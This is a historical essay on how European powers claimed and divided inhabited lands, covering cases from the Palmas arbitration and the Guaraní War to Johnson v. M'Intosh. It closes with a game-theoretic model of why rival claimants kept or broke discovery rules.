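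The evidence mattered more once the two governments had to work out what Spain was returning. George Vancouver, for Britain, and Juan Francisco de la Bodega y Quadra, for Spain, met at Nootka in 1792. Bodega had taken statements from Maquinna and the Americans, and he offered only the small plot where Meares's hut had stood. Vancouver wanted the whole cove. They could not agree, so they referred the question to their governments. In 1793 Spain agreed to pay 210,000 dollars for the ships, about a third of what Meares had demanded.

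In January 1794 Britain and Spain agreed that neither would keep a permanent settlement at Nootka. Both could use the harbour, and they would help each other prevent any other nation from claiming sovereignty there. In March 1795 their officers met at the cove, raised the British flag, lowered it and left. Maquinna's people then took down the Spanish buildings and put up their own houses.

Britain won the concession with its fleet, but the wording of the convention still did Spain some lasting damage, because Spain had accepted in writing that its rights on that coast reached only about as far as its settlements.

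### The rules of 1885

Effective occupation means settling or governing a place, not just seeing or marking it. European powers first wrote a general version of this requirement into a treaty at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they met to regulate trade and new claims in Africa without inviting any African ruler.

Article 34 of the Berlin Act required a power that took new land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other powers so that they could make any claims of their own. Article 35 required powers to maintain enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where they had agreed on it, freedom of trade, so raising a flag was not enough.

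The two articles covered less than their reputation suggests. They applied only to new acquisitions on the coast, not in the interior, and European powers already claimed most of the coast by 1885. Article 35 also left out protectorates because Britain did not want the duty of governing them. In a protectorate, a European power controlled a territory's foreign relations but claimed not to have annexed it. The American delegate, John Kasson, suggested that claimants should also have to obtain the inhabitants' voluntary consent. The conference noted his remarks but did not adopt the idea.

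According to Fitzmaurice, many nineteenth-century lawyers conceded that African and Asian rulers had "personal" sovereignty over their people, but held that only modern states had sovereignty over territory. This theory suited protectorates because a European power could treat territorial sovereignty as unclaimed and acquire it by occupation, while leaving the ruler in place and signing treaties with him.

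Those treaties became the usual evidence in the interior. In November 1894 the British officer Frederick Lugard reached Nikki, the capital of a kingdom in what is now Benin, and obtained a treaty about two weeks before a French expedition obtained another. The French argued that Lugard's was worthless because the king had not signed it. They later sent troops to occupy the area, and in the settlement of 1898 France kept Nikki despite Lugard's earlier treaty.

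### The Island of Palmas

In January 1906 the American general Leonard Wood visited Palmas, or Miangas, a small inhabited island about fifty miles off the southern Philippines. The United States believed it had acquired the island from Spain with the rest of the Philippines in 1898, so Wood was surprised to find a Dutch flag flying on the beach. The two governments sent the dispute to a single arbitrator, the Swiss lawyer Max Huber, who ruled in April 1928 in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928).

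Spain could sell only what it owned, so Huber had to decide whether it had owned Palmas in 1898. The American case began with discovery. Members of Charles V's 1525 expedition to the Moluccas had apparently seen the island in October 1526, but no record showed that they had landed. When the Americans asked the Spanish government for help, it replied that Palmas lay within the limits of Alexander VI's bull and the agreement with Portugal over the Moluccas, so the island had belonged to Spain "at least by right". It had found no precise record of Spain ever governing the island. If Spain meant the sale at Zaragoza in 1529, the agreement weakened its claim, because the line drawn there had left Palmas on Portugal's side.

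Both governments accepted that sixteenth-century law determined the legal effect of discovery at the time. Huber added that, while the old law decided whether a right had come into existence, whether that right still existed in 1898 depended on how the law had developed since. He wrote that from the middle of the eighteenth century, international law had increasingly required occupation to be effective.

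This allowed him to avoid deciding what the law of 1526 had been, because the United States lost either way. If discovery had given Spain full sovereignty, Spain had failed to maintain it by governing. If discovery had given only an inchoate title, meaning an incomplete right that lapses unless occupation follows, Spain had failed to complete it within a reasonable time. His award is therefore not evidence against Keller and his colleagues. They were writing about ceremonies before 1800, and nobody had alleged one at Palmas.

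The American lawyer Philip Jessup objected that Huber's second step would unsettle the world's borders, because every state would have to keep checking whether its old titles still satisfied the latest law. Huber justified the step by arguing that sovereignty includes duties. A state that keeps other states out of a territory must protect their rights and their citizens there, and it cannot do this if it is absent. The powers at Berlin had required authority on the African coast for much the same reason.

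Huber dismissed the other American arguments more quickly. The Treaty of Münster of 1648 let Spain and the Netherlands keep the places that they "hold and possess", which could hardly include an island that had only been sighted. He found no rule that an island belongs to the nearest large territory. He also found the maps unreliable, since several showed neighbouring islands that did not exist or were probably Palmas itself under other names.

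The Dutch evidence was better, though still limited. From 1677 onwards, the Dutch East India Company had made contracts with the rulers of the Sangi Islands, who received tribute from the people of Palmas. There was also a tax list with 88 taxpayers on the island at one florin each, and a Dutch coat of arms delivered in 1896. But the Dutch official who visited in 1895 thought he was the first of his service to go there, and the islanders told him that no European had come before. Huber admitted that the evidence had considerable gaps, but he thought that a small and distant island needed little government, and that it was enough if a rival could reasonably have found out who was governing it.

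He added that the Netherlands would have won even if this evidence had fallen short. The two governments' agreement required him to give the island to one of them, so he could choose the stronger claim. A flag, a coat of arms and a few official visits were at least the beginning of an occupation, and they outweighed an old discovery that Spain had never followed up. His reasoning is very close to the relative standard that Benton and Straumann find among earlier claimants, except that here an arbitrator with authority over both sides applied it.

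The islanders supplied much of the evidence, including testimony from elderly residents about the tribute. A Dutch missionary had reported in 1895 that the island's chief refused a flag that a Spanish naval officer tried to force on him. Huber took this as a sign of Spanish weakness, because a government that believed it owned the island would have insisted or complained to the Dutch.

The contracts mattered most. In the earliest, the company required the ruler to keep out other nations, particularly Spain, and there was no record of a Spanish protest for more than two centuries. Huber held that contracts with native rulers "not recognized as members of the community of nations" were not treaties and could not create rights as treaties did, but that an arbitrator could take them into account as facts. The Netherlands could therefore use a ruler's promise to defeat the United States' claim,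 even though the ruler could not have enforced the same contract against the Netherlands under international law.

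## What the rule did to the inhabitants

Huber's award changed little for the people of Palmas, who kept the government they already had. Other inhabitants lost far more when claimants settled their disputes. Two crowns could exchange a district and its people by a treaty those people had not joined. A government that was the only lawful buyer of the inhabitants' land could pay them little for it. A people who had benefited from a quarrel between two claimants could be left without an ally once it ended.

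### The seven missions

From 1610 Jesuit missionaries gathered many of the Guaraní, who lived along the Paraná and Uruguay rivers, into Christian towns. Slave raiders from São Paulo, in Portuguese Brazil, were attacking the region. Quarleri (2008), in *Gobierno y liderazgo jesuítico-guaraní en tiempos de guerra (1752-1756)*, explains that the caciques, or chiefs, who agreed to settle in the towns mostly wanted royal protection for their people and land. In return the Guaraní guarded Spain's frontier, and in 1649 their soldiers became a royal militia. Each town kept a store of weapons and had an elected council of Guaraní officials.

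The seven towns east of the Uruguay that Spain gave up for Sacramento in 1750 were San Nicolás, San Miguel, San Luis, San Lorenzo, San Juan, San Ángel and San Borja. Quarleri says thirty thousand people had to leave, probably a round figure, since a Jesuit census counted 26,362. They could take their movable goods and would receive 28,000 pesos among them, or about one peso each. They would lose their houses, churches, fields, cattle ranches and the groves where they gathered *yerba mate* for tea.

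Spain had valued the towns as a barrier against Portugal. Quarleri argues that once Spain had come to terms with Portugal, the towns lost the protection this role had given them. They had also failed to stop the Portuguese advance or the smuggling through Sacramento, and Spanish colonists wanted the towns' cattle.

At first the leaders of every town except San Nicolás agreed to move, because they did not want to live under the Portuguese. The first families left in mid-1752. But the towns could not agree on new sites, and a rumour spread that the Jesuits had secretly sold the land to Portugal. The rumour had some basis, because the Jesuits had received royal money for the move and the Portuguese had once offered to buy the land from Spain. The families went home and joined the resistance. Men from San Miguel turned back the first party of surveyors who came to mark the border.

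The Guaraní wrote a great deal during the dispute, as Neumann notes in *Kurusu Kuatia (Inscribed Cross)* (2024). In July 1753 their town councils sent letters to José de Andonaegui, the governor of Buenos Aires. They argued that they held their land under a pact with the king of Spain, whose authority their ancestors had accepted when they entered the missions. They said the king had broken the pact by giving the land away, so they had a right to resist. Spanish officials said the Jesuits must have composed the letters. Some priests did advise the councils, but Quarleri points out that Indigenous rebels elsewhere made similar arguments after Spain had expelled the Jesuits. The idea of a pact also fitted the Guaraní expectation that chiefs owed something to their followers.

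The Guaraní appealed to their own king because they had nobody else to appeal to. In earlier decades, a people on this border might have threatened to switch allegiance to the other crown. But in 1750 the other crown was taking their land, and the two kings had promised to carry out the exchange together.

Not everyone wanted to fight. In four of the seven towns the *corregidor*, the head of the council, insisted on moving, and his opponents replaced him. Many caciques withdrew from the resistance after Andonaegui declared war. The rebels found allies in Guaraní towns west of the river, some of which had ranches on the eastern side. Some Charrúa, Guenoa and Minuán people joined them, although these peoples had never accepted mission life and had often fought the missions.

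In 1754 a Spanish army advanced from the south and a Portuguese army from the east. The Portuguese commander, Gomes Freire de Andrada, was the governor of Rio de Janeiro. He wrote to the caciques that someone was evidently hiding the Spanish king's decisions from them, and that under "a treaty of division" he was to receive the towns on that side of the Uruguay. The letter survives in a copy published as *Carta Gomes Freire de Andrade Guerra Guaranitica* (2016). He sent it with some Guaraní prisoners and a volunteer interpreter. According to the heading of the copy, the prisoners stripped and killed the interpreter as soon as they had crossed the Pardo River.

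That October about 2,000 Guaraní and 200 allies gathered in front of the Portuguese forts, and Freire proposed a truce. The Spaniards defeated another Guaraní force in the south, but neither army occupied the missions that year.

The two armies joined for a second campaign with about 3,000 men. On 7 February 1756 they killed Sepé Tiarayú, the best-known Guaraní commander, in a skirmish. Three days later they met the main Guaraní force at Caiboaté. Quarleri puts the Guaraní dead there at about 1,500. One count gives 1,511, against four on the other side, which suggests a massacre more than a battle. Quarleri thinks disunity contributed to the defeat, because soldiers obeyed their own caciques and no general could command all the towns, but the Guaraní also faced a better-trained enemy.

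The armies then occupied the towns and forced the inhabitants across the river. A census in 1756 counted 14,284 people from the seven missions, roughly half the earlier population. The deaths at Caiboaté explain only a small part of the decline, and many of the missing had presumably fled. In 1761 Spain and Portugal annulled the treaty, again without involving the Guaraní, and the towns returned to Spain.

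### The price of land with one buyer

In North America, claimants more often bought land than took it in battle. The United States paid over 800 million dollars for Indian land, and Felix Cohen, a founder of the modern study of American Indian law, saw this as evidence of an effort to deal fairly. Eric Kades argues instead, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), that colonial and American lawmakers chose the rules that let settlers obtain the land at the lowest cost to themselves. Buying was usually cheaper than war, especially if the sellers could deal with only one buyer.

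The US Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1823. Two land companies had bought large tracts from the Illinois and Piankashaw nations in 1773 and 1775. The United States later bought the same region and sold some of it to William McIntosh, and the companies' heirs sued him. In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the nations had rightfully possessed the land and that their chiefs had authority from their own people to sell it. He still ruled against the heirs, writing that discovery had given the discovering nation "the sole right of acquiring the soil from the natives" and that this right had passed from Britain to the United States.

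Marshall wrote as though the limits on the inhabitants' right to sell land followed automatically from the rule among European crowns. Kades distinguishes two bans. The rule of discovery barred French and Spanish buyers from territory Britain had claimed, and a separate domestic law stopped British subjects from buying there privately. A crown could adopt the first without the second, and French officials in Illinois sometimes let colonists buy directly from the inhabitants. The English colonies chose both bans. Massachusetts banned private purchases by 1634, and almost every other colony followed once it began buying much land.

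An example shows how the two bans affected the price. Suppose a nation values a piece of land at 20 and won't sell it for less. One buyer values the land at 100 and another at 90. If they bid against each other, the second buyer drops out at 90, and the first gets the land for slightly more than that. The nation gains about 70 from the sale, and the buyer gains about 10.

If the law excludes the second buyer, the first buyer still gets the land, but the bidding no longer pushes the price up to 90. The owner will accept anything above 20 and the buyer will pay anything below 100, so the price depends on how well each can bargain.

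| Situation | Price | Owner's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buyers compete | About 90 | About 70 | About 10 |
| One buyer, and the two sides split the gain evenly | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| One buyer, and the owner has to take what is offered | Just over 20 | Almost nothing | Almost 80 |

The total gain is about 80 in every row, and the land always goes to the same buyer. An owner who bargains as well as the buyer still loses about 30 because of the ban, and one who bargains less well can lose as much as 70.

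Kades uses an example to show why buyers needed a law to achieve this. Two settlers want two one-acre plots, which they can resell for three dollars each. If they agree not to compete, each buys one plot for two cents and makes $2.98. If both break the agreement, the price rises to a dollar and each makes two dollars. But if only one breaks it, he gets both plots for a dollar each and makes four dollars, while the other makes nothing. Each settler therefore does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they kept it. The ban on private purchases solved this problem for the settlers by making their government the only buyer. The figures are roughly realistic. Kades reports that Indian nations typically received about two cents an acre or less, while the government's minimum price to settlers was for a time two dollars.

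Kades acknowledges that a single buyer does not always get such a low price. If only one nation has a claim to a piece of land, the buyer cannot get it from anyone else either. He therefore looks for other reasons why the United States bargained so well. It could threaten war, although fighting was expensive. Settlers near the border also brought diseases and killed or drove away the game. Suppose the nation in the example lives by hunting and most of the deer disappear, so that the land is worth only 10 to it. An even split of the gain now gives a price of 55 instead of 60, and a hard bargainer can offer just over 10. The price also falls if the nation expects to lose its land in a war, because keeping the land is then worth less to it.

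Defenders of the ban could say that it protected the inhabitants from swindlers and prevented conflicting deeds, which were both real problems. Kades replies that a government concerned only with these problems could have acted as an auctioneer, checking that the nation wanted to sell, taking bids from settlers and handing over the proceeds after deducting its costs. No colony or state did this regularly.

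His argument about prices is stronger than his argument about motives. He assumes that lawmakers acted out of self-interest, but a low price does not show that they wanted it low. Officials who feared that fraud would provoke a war might have adopted the same ban. Whatever its purpose, the ban cost the sellers money, and they had no vote in the assemblies that passed it.

The Illinois and Piankashaw were partial exceptions. They had already sold their land to the companies when the United States bought it between 1803 and 1809, so they received two payments. Kades calls them the real winners of the case. By then disease and war had reduced the Illinois from about 10,500 people in 1680 to about 500.

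### The Haudenosaunee between two crowns

Inhabitants could bargain better where two claimants wanted their help. The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a league of five nations in what is now New York State. They lived between the English at Albany and the French at Montreal, and both crowns claimed authority over them. In the 1690s they fought France as allies of the English and lost perhaps half their warriors. England made peace with France in 1697 and left the Haudenosaunee largely alone against the French and their allies around the Great Lakes.

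In the summer of 1701 the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) negotiated with both England and France. At Albany in July, they gave the English king a deed to a vast hunting territory around the Great Lakes and asked him to protect their right to hunt there. At Montreal a few weeks later, they made peace with France and its allies and promised to stay neutral in future wars between the two crowns.

The Haudenosaunee gave up little in the deed, because France's allies had already driven them out of much of the territory. The English were glad to have it because they could use it against France. The French stopped attacking the Haudenosaunee in return for their neutrality. The Haudenosaunee had been too weak to go on fighting but were still strong enough to be dangerous as someone else's ally. Historians disagree about whether the settlement was a diplomatic triumph or a way of limiting a defeat, and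 it was probably some of both.

For the next half-century the Haudenosaunee mostly stayed out of the wars between France and Britain, and both sides gave them presents and competed for their trade. Peter Wraxall, a British official who worked on the colony's Indian records, wrote in the 1750s that keeping a balance between the British and the French was the guiding principle of Indian politics.

The rivals still made agreements about the Haudenosaunee without them. In the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713, France acknowledged the five nations as subject to Britain, a status they had never accepted. Marshall recounts that Britain later relied on that article to support its claim to the Ohio country. A claimant could therefore cite either a treaty with the inhabitants or a treaty about them, depending on which supported its claim.

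### After France left

In the Treaty of Paris of 1763, France gave up Canada and its claims east of the Mississippi to Britain. Inhabitants held much of this land, and none of them signed the treaty. In Marshall's account, the treaty also divided the right to buy land from them. Britain had given up its claims west of the river, so a British attempt to buy land from the inhabitants there would have counted as an invasion of French territory. Spain soon took over France's claims in the west under a secret treaty with France. The inhabitants east of the river could now deal only with Britain.

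The inhabitants did not agree that France had anything to give away. In 1761, after the French had surrendered Canada, the Ojibwe leader Minavavana told the English trader Alexander Henry that Britain had conquered the French but not his people. Henry published this nearly fifty years later, so the wording may be his own. But other leaders in the region also held that the French had lived there with the inhabitants' permission.

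The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, thought he no longer needed to buy the inhabitants' friendship. He cut back the annual presents the French had given and restricted sales of gunpowder, which people needed for hunting. Before 1760, a nation that disliked British terms could go to the French.

In May 1763 the Odawa leader Pontiac besieged Detroit. By the end of June, warriors from many nations, including the Senecas, the westernmost of the Haudenosaunee, had taken eight smaller British forts. The other Haudenosaunee nations mostly stayed out. Pontiac hoped that France would return and fight beside him, but that autumn a French officer in Illinois told him that France and Britain had made peace and advised him to stop. He gave up the siege soon afterwards, though fighting continued elsewhere. He did not make a formal peace until 1766.

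The war won some concessions. Britain recalled Amherst and went back to giving presents and selling gunpowder. In October 1763 George III issued a proclamation that reserved the land west of the Appalachian Mountains for the inhabitants and banned private purchases there. His ministers had been planning it before they heard of the war, but the war gave them a reason to hurry. The proclamation promised the inhabitants protection from settlers and fraudulent buyers, though settlers crossed the mountains anyway. It also made the crown the only lawful buyer, and Kades thinks that preventing competition for land was part of its purpose.

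The Haudenosaunee still had some influence because the crown, as sole buyer, needed a seller whose signature looked convincing. In 1768, at Fort Stanwix in New York, they sold the crown a large area south of the Ohio River for about £10,000. They claimed the land by an old conquest, but the Shawnee hunted there and had not agreed to the sale. The British found it convenient to accept the Haudenosaunee claim, so the Shawnee lost land through a sale made by another Indigenous power.

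After American independence, the nations north of the Ohio again dealt with two powers, because Britain kept Detroit and other forts on the American side of the new border. In August 1793 American commissioners told them that the United States had acquired from the king the exclusive right to buy their land. The nations replied, in a text Kades reprints, that they had never given the king or anyone else such a right. They said that if white people had made a treaty about it among themselves, that was white people's own affair, and the nations remained free to sell "whenever and to whomever we please".

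They could say so with some confidence while they expected British help. A year later an American army defeated them near a British fort on the Maumee River, in what is now Ohio, and the garrison shut its gates on the retreating warriors. In the 1795 Treaty of Greenville, the Native nations gave up most of Ohio and promised to sell any other land only to the United States.

### Kongo and the worth of baptism

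If Christianity was really the condition for joining the claimants, a ruler who converted should have gained a place among them. Kongo, a large kingdom south of the mouth of the Congo River, was the best test of this in Africa.

King Nzinga a Nkuwu of Kongo accepted baptism in 1491, eight years after the first Portuguese ships arrived, and took the name João. He therefore became a Christian before Christmas 1492, the deadline for Alexander VI's exception for lands held by Christian rulers. Nobody had to apply that exception to him, because Kongo lay in Portugal's sphere, not Castile's, but he was no longer one of the pagans whom Nicholas V had allowed Portugal to conquer.

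For a long time Portugal did treat Kongo differently. João's son Afonso I, who ruled from about 1506 to the early 1540s, founded schools and built churches. The kings of Portugal called him their brother and exchanged ambassadors with him. Afonso's son Henrique studied in Lisbon and became a bishop. No ruler in Virginia or the Moluccas had such dealings with a European court.

Although Afonso was Christian, he could not control his kingdom's trade. In 1526 he complained to John III of Portugal that Portuguese merchants were kidnapping free people, including nobles and his own relatives, and selling them as slaves. Afonso himself sold prisoners of war and objected mainly to the enslavement of his subjects. He appointed officials to check where captives had come from, but the slave trade continued to grow.

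Kongo's kings also wanted to deal with the pope directly, because Portugal had the right to nominate bishops in its overseas sphere and could use that right to control the Church in Kongo. In 1596 Pope Clement VIII gave Kongo its own diocese, but the Portuguese crown still chose the bishop. King Álvaro II sent an ambassador, António Manuel, who reached Rome in January 1608 after a journey of more than three years and died within days. Pope Paul V visited him on his deathbed and gave him a splendid funeral. These honors were a mark of recognition, but Portugal kept its right to nominate the bishops.

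In 1622 the Portuguese governor of Angola, the colony to the south, invaded Kongo. The Kongo army drove his forces out, and King Pedro II protested to the pope and to Philip IV, who ruled both Spain and Portugal. Philip's government disowned the war, and some of the people the invaders had enslaved came home from Brazil. Pedro received the hearing a Christian king could expect, but his religion was not the only reason to satisfy him. His army had just won, and he was inviting the Dutch to attack Angola with him.

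The Dutch took Luanda, the capital of Angola, in 1641 and became Kongo's allies, but the Portuguese recovered it in 1648. In 1665 a Portuguese army fought Kongo at Mbwila and killed King António I. The victors cut off his head and buried it with Christian rites at Luanda. Civil war then broke up the kingdom. Kongo still had a Catholic king in 1885, but the powers at the Berlin Conference excluded him and every other African ruler.

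Conversion gave Kongo's kings access to Lisbon and Rome that other African rulers lacked, so the membership test was more than a pretext. But the existing members decided how far to apply it, and they more readily recognised a Christian king when he was also strong. The Guaraní had been Christians for more than a century by 1750, but they were subjects of Spain, and the test protected a Christian people only from other crowns. Once the Spanish king had agreed to give up their land, Portugal did not have to consider their religion.

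### Tlaxcala and the rewards of alliance

Some conquered peoples and families kept land or rank because they had helped the conqueror or because he needed their help to govern. Tlaxcala, a group of allied towns east of what is now Mexico City, was an enemy of the Aztec empire. Its warriors fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived in 1519, then allied with him, and thousands joined the siege that destroyed the Aztec capital in 1521.

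In much of Mexico, the Spanish crown assigned people's labour and tribute to individual Spaniards, but it kept Tlaxcala under its own authority. Tlaxcalan nobles continued to govern through a town council, and in 1535 Charles V gave the city a coat of arms. In 1591 about four hundred Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle on Mexico's northern frontier in exchange for noble rank, freedom from tribute and the right to carry arms and ride horses.

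Members of the defeated Aztec dynasty also did well. In 1526 Cortés granted the town of Tacuba, with its tribute, to Isabel, a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma, and her descendants kept an income from it for generations. The townspeople paid that tribute, so the wealth an elite kept is a poor measure of how its people fared.

The Tlaxcalans had to keep defending what they had won. They sent delegations to Spain and had artists paint their part in the conquest, because officials in Mexico tended to forget it. They still had to supply maize to the crown every year, and Spanish ranchers moved into their province despite royal orders to stay out. They could petition the king as loyal subjects, but they could not complain to another crown or make a treaty with one.

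The Guaraní militia had earned its privileges from the same crown in much the same way. But Tlaxcala was in the middle of Spanish Mexico and no other European crown claimed it, so Spain never had occasion to trade it away.

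## Why rivals kept the rule and when they broke it

No court could make Spain and Portugal carry out their 1750 agreement to exchange the seven missions for Sacramento, and no one could have forced Castile to stay west of the Tordesillas line. Claimants still kept such rules much of the time, though they also broke them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation for both.

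### A contest over land worth 10

Suppose two evenly matched claimants want land worth 10 to either of them. Each can claim it and be ready to fight, or yield. If both claim, they fight. One of them wins the land, but they lose a combined 16 in the fighting, so each can expect (10 − 16)/2, or −3. If both yield, they share the land.

| | The rival claims | The rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| **The claimant claims** | −3 each | 10 for the claimant, 0 for the rival |
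| **The claimant yields** | 0 for the claimant, 10 for the rival | 5 each |

Against a rival who always claims, it is better to yield and get 0 than to fight for −3. Against a rival who always yields, it is better to claim and get 10 than to share and get 5. If nothing distinguishes the two claimants, the only balanced outcome is one in which each claims some of the time and the other cannot predict when. Let *p* be the probability that each one claims. The balance holds when claiming and yielding have the same expected result:

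−3*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 0*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 5/8, or 0.625. Each claimant then has an expected payoff of 5 × 0.375, or 1.875. They fight in about 39% of contests, and their combined losses from fighting average 6.25 per contest, over land worth 10.

Now suppose both follow the rule that the first discoverer keeps the land. The discoverer claims, the latecomer yields, and they never fight. If each is equally likely to be first, each averages 5. Once both expect the rule to hold, they don't need a judge, because neither gains by breaking it alone. A latecomer who claims expects −3 instead of 0, and a discoverer who yields gets 5 instead of 10.

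The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) worked out this result for animals in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, and one of their examples was a contest between a "discoverer" and a "late-comer". They showed that when nothing separates the contestants, the probability of claiming is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, which is 10/16 here. If the prize is worth more than the loss from injury, both always fight. But a difference that both contestants can see can settle the contest, even when it has no effect on who is stronger or who wants the prize more. The rule that owners fight and intruders yield later became known as the bourgeois strategy.

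The opposite rule, under which the latecomer takes the land and the discoverer leaves, is just as stable in theory. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), a set of lecture notes, repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider that seems to behave this way. A spider driven from its home moves into a neighbour's, and the neighbour leaves to look for another. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* points out that such cases are rare. People also seem to favour the possessor. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2021), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, had volunteers play a version of this game and found that possession led them towards letting the possessor keep the asset, never towards the opposite rule. They coordinated best when the possessor had earned the asset. Spain's negotiators made a similar argument in 1559, telling the French that Spain alone had borne the labour and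 expense of discovery.

An owner may also win because it is stronger on its own ground. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference between contestants is completely unrelated to strength or stakes. A captain who sailed away from a Portuguese fort may have respected Portugal's claim or feared the fort's guns.

### Why discovery, and why a line

A convention is a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. The economist Robert Sugden extended the biologists' account to human property. *Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) begins with British drivers, who almost always keep to the left. People who ignore the laws on seat belts and even on drunken driving still keep left, and fear of the police is not the main reason. In a passage quoted by Crawford (2022), Sugden concluded that a society can have order without anyone imposing it.

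Unlike drivers, who mostly care only that everyone uses the same side of the road, claimants cared who got the land. Many possible rules would have avoided a fight, such as drawing lots or taking turns. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) studied how people settle on one solution when several would work. He gave volunteers puzzles in which they had to match a partner's choice without communicating. In one, two commanders had to divide a map and would clash if their lines differed. Most people drew the boundary along the river, and the 15 who did not drew 14 different lines.

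Schelling called an outcome that stands out in this way a focal point. A focal point does not have to be fair. In another puzzle, two players won money only if they both chose heads or both chose tails. Heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, and tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 people in the second player's position, 15 chose heads, although matching on tails would have paid them more.

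A suggestion from a third party with no power can have the same effect. Schelling asked 15 people to imagine that the loser and the finder of $16 could not agree on a reward, and that a mediator proposed $5. All 15 accepted the figure. Alexander VI was a partisan and not a mediator, but the two crowns kept the form of his line and only moved it farther west. John II had reportedly first wanted an east-west line through the Canaries. That line would have stood out just as clearly on a chart, so prominence alone cannot explain the choice.

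The line replaced the race to arrive first, but the game works the same way, because the two sides can settle claims by any difference they can both see.

### The inhabitants as a cost

The claimants in the game treat the land as empty. If people live there and their resistance reduces its value to the holder by 4, through garrisons, lost crops and dead settlers, the land is worth 6. With the rule, each claimant averages 3. Without it, each claims with a probability of 6/16, or 0.375, and again expects 1.875, because less frequent fighting offsets the land's lower value.

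| Cost of resistance | Value left to the holder | Average with the rule | Average without it | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1.875 | 3.125 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.875 | 1.125 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain from the rule equals the square of the remaining value divided by 32, so it shrinks faster than the value does. When resistance costs 10, the discoverer gains nothing by using its right, and when resistance costs more than 10, it loses by staying.

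Something like this happened on Chesapeake Bay. Spanish Jesuits founded a mission there in 1570, and local people killed them a few months later. Spain stopped trying to settle the bay but never gave up its claim. In 1607 the English founded Jamestown in the same region.

Resistance can also give claimants a stronger reason to agree. Suppose it reduces a claimant's payoff by 4 when a rival is arming the inhabitants and by nothing when the rivals are at peace. Each claimant then averages 5 with the rule and 1.875 without it, and the difference is the full gain in the first row of the table. The inhabitants' alliances with one crown against another therefore made conquest more expensive, but also gave the two crowns more reason to settle.

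### How far Spain and Portugal complied

Spain and Portugal did not go to war with each other between the Treaty of Tordesillas and 1580, when Philip II of Spain took the Portuguese throne. The treaty also held in at least one case where a rule of first arrival would have favoured Castile. The Castilian captain Vicente Yáñez Pinzón reached the coast of Brazil in January 1500, about three months before Cabral arrived for Portugal. Ferdinand and Isabella authorised Pinzón to settle part of the coast, but he never did, and Castile left eastern Brazil to Portugal.

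By 1552 the two crowns were protecting their overseas trade together. Portugal agreed to keep twenty small armed ships cruising within sight of its coast, with larger ones farther out, and to send ten ships to the Azores every April. Charles V was to send ten of his own to the same islands and keep half of them all year off Cape St Vincent, where ships arrived from Peru and the Caribbean. Each fleet would help the other crown's subjects against corsairs (sea raiders), many of them French.

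Both crowns had a good deal to lose if the rule collapsed. Portugal had been first in Africa and the Indian Ocean, and Castile in the Caribbean. In the game, a claimant that expects to be first 30% of the time averages 3 under the rule, compared with 1.875 without it. A claimant does worse under the rule only if it expects to be first less than about 19% of the time, which was true of neither crown.

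Repeated dealings help preserve the rule when the prize is unusually large. If a piece of land is worth 20 and a fight still does 16 in damage, a latecomer who claims it expects to gain 2, which is a reason to break the rule. But if the breach ends the rule for later contests over land worth 10, the latecomer loses 3.125 in each, so even one such contest would outweigh the gain. Spain and Portugal shared a long border, and their royal families intermarried in almost every generation, so each could expect to need the other again.

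Maynard Smith and Parker found that contestants start fighting again when they are unsure which of them is the owner. The worst dispute between Spain and Portugal, over the Moluccas, fits this finding well, because neither crown could prove which side of the line the islands were on.

Other breaches, in the Philippines and the Amazon, fit a simpler explanation, that each crown took land on the other's side when it expected little opposition. A Portuguese fleet did blockade the Spanish settlement at Cebu, in the Philippines, for some months in 1568–69, but then left. For most of the sixteenth century, both crowns already had more coast than they could use, so they gave up little by keeping the treaty. Their long peace is evidence that the rule suited them, but it does not show whether they would have kept the rule if they had stood to gain more by breaking it.

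### Florida, 1565

France had no share under the treaty, so it had nothing to lose from its collapse. But France could not end the rule by itself. In the game, a French claim to a coast has an average payoff of -3 if Spain is certain to fight for it. A latecomer should claim only if it thinks the owner will fight less than 62.5% of the time. Spain claimed far more coast than it could guard, and French captains repeatedly tested Spain. In 1555 one of them, Jacques de Sores, captured and sacked Havana.

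Spain claimed Florida, but its attempts to settle there had failed, most recently in 1561. In 1564 French colonists, many of them Protestants, built Fort Caroline near what is now Jacksonville. The fort was close to the route Spanish ships took to carry silver home, so Philip II had a reason to fight for the area that had little to do with the value of the land. He sent Pedro Menéndez de Avilés, who founded St Augustine in September 1565. Storms wrecked the French ships sent to attack him, and he marched overland to Fort Caroline and took it by surprise. His men killed most of the shipwreck survivors after they surrendered. Several hundred French people died in all.

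The French court protested but did not go to war. France had recently emerged from one civil war and was about to enter another. In 1568 a French captain, Dominique de Gourgues, paid for his own expedition, joined forces with local Timucua warriors and killed the Spanish garrison that had occupied the fort, but the two kings remained at peace.

After Menéndez showed that Spain would fight for this coast, France did not try to settle it again for generations. But he had not shown that Spain could fight everywhere, and raiding continued. It was also cheaper than colonising. A privateer, a private captain licensed to attack enemy ships, bore most of the expense and risk himself, and his king could disown him. Schelling's and Maynard Smith's models treat each claimant as a single player, but a crown whose subjects did the fighting could gain from a contest without bearing all the losses.

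### Was there peace beyond the line?

The French and Spanish kings made peace at Cateau-Cambrésis in April 1559. *The British Question 1559–69* (2008), a chapter in a Cambridge history of modern Europe, calls it "a peace of exhaustion" and says it lasted because no western state felt strong enough to risk another general war. The negotiators argued at length about the Indies. Three years earlier, in the Truce of Vaucelles, France had promised that its subjects would not sail to the Spanish Indies without a licence, and had agreed that Spain could use force against those who did and the truce would still stand. But the truce had collapsed within a year, and France would not repeat the promise.

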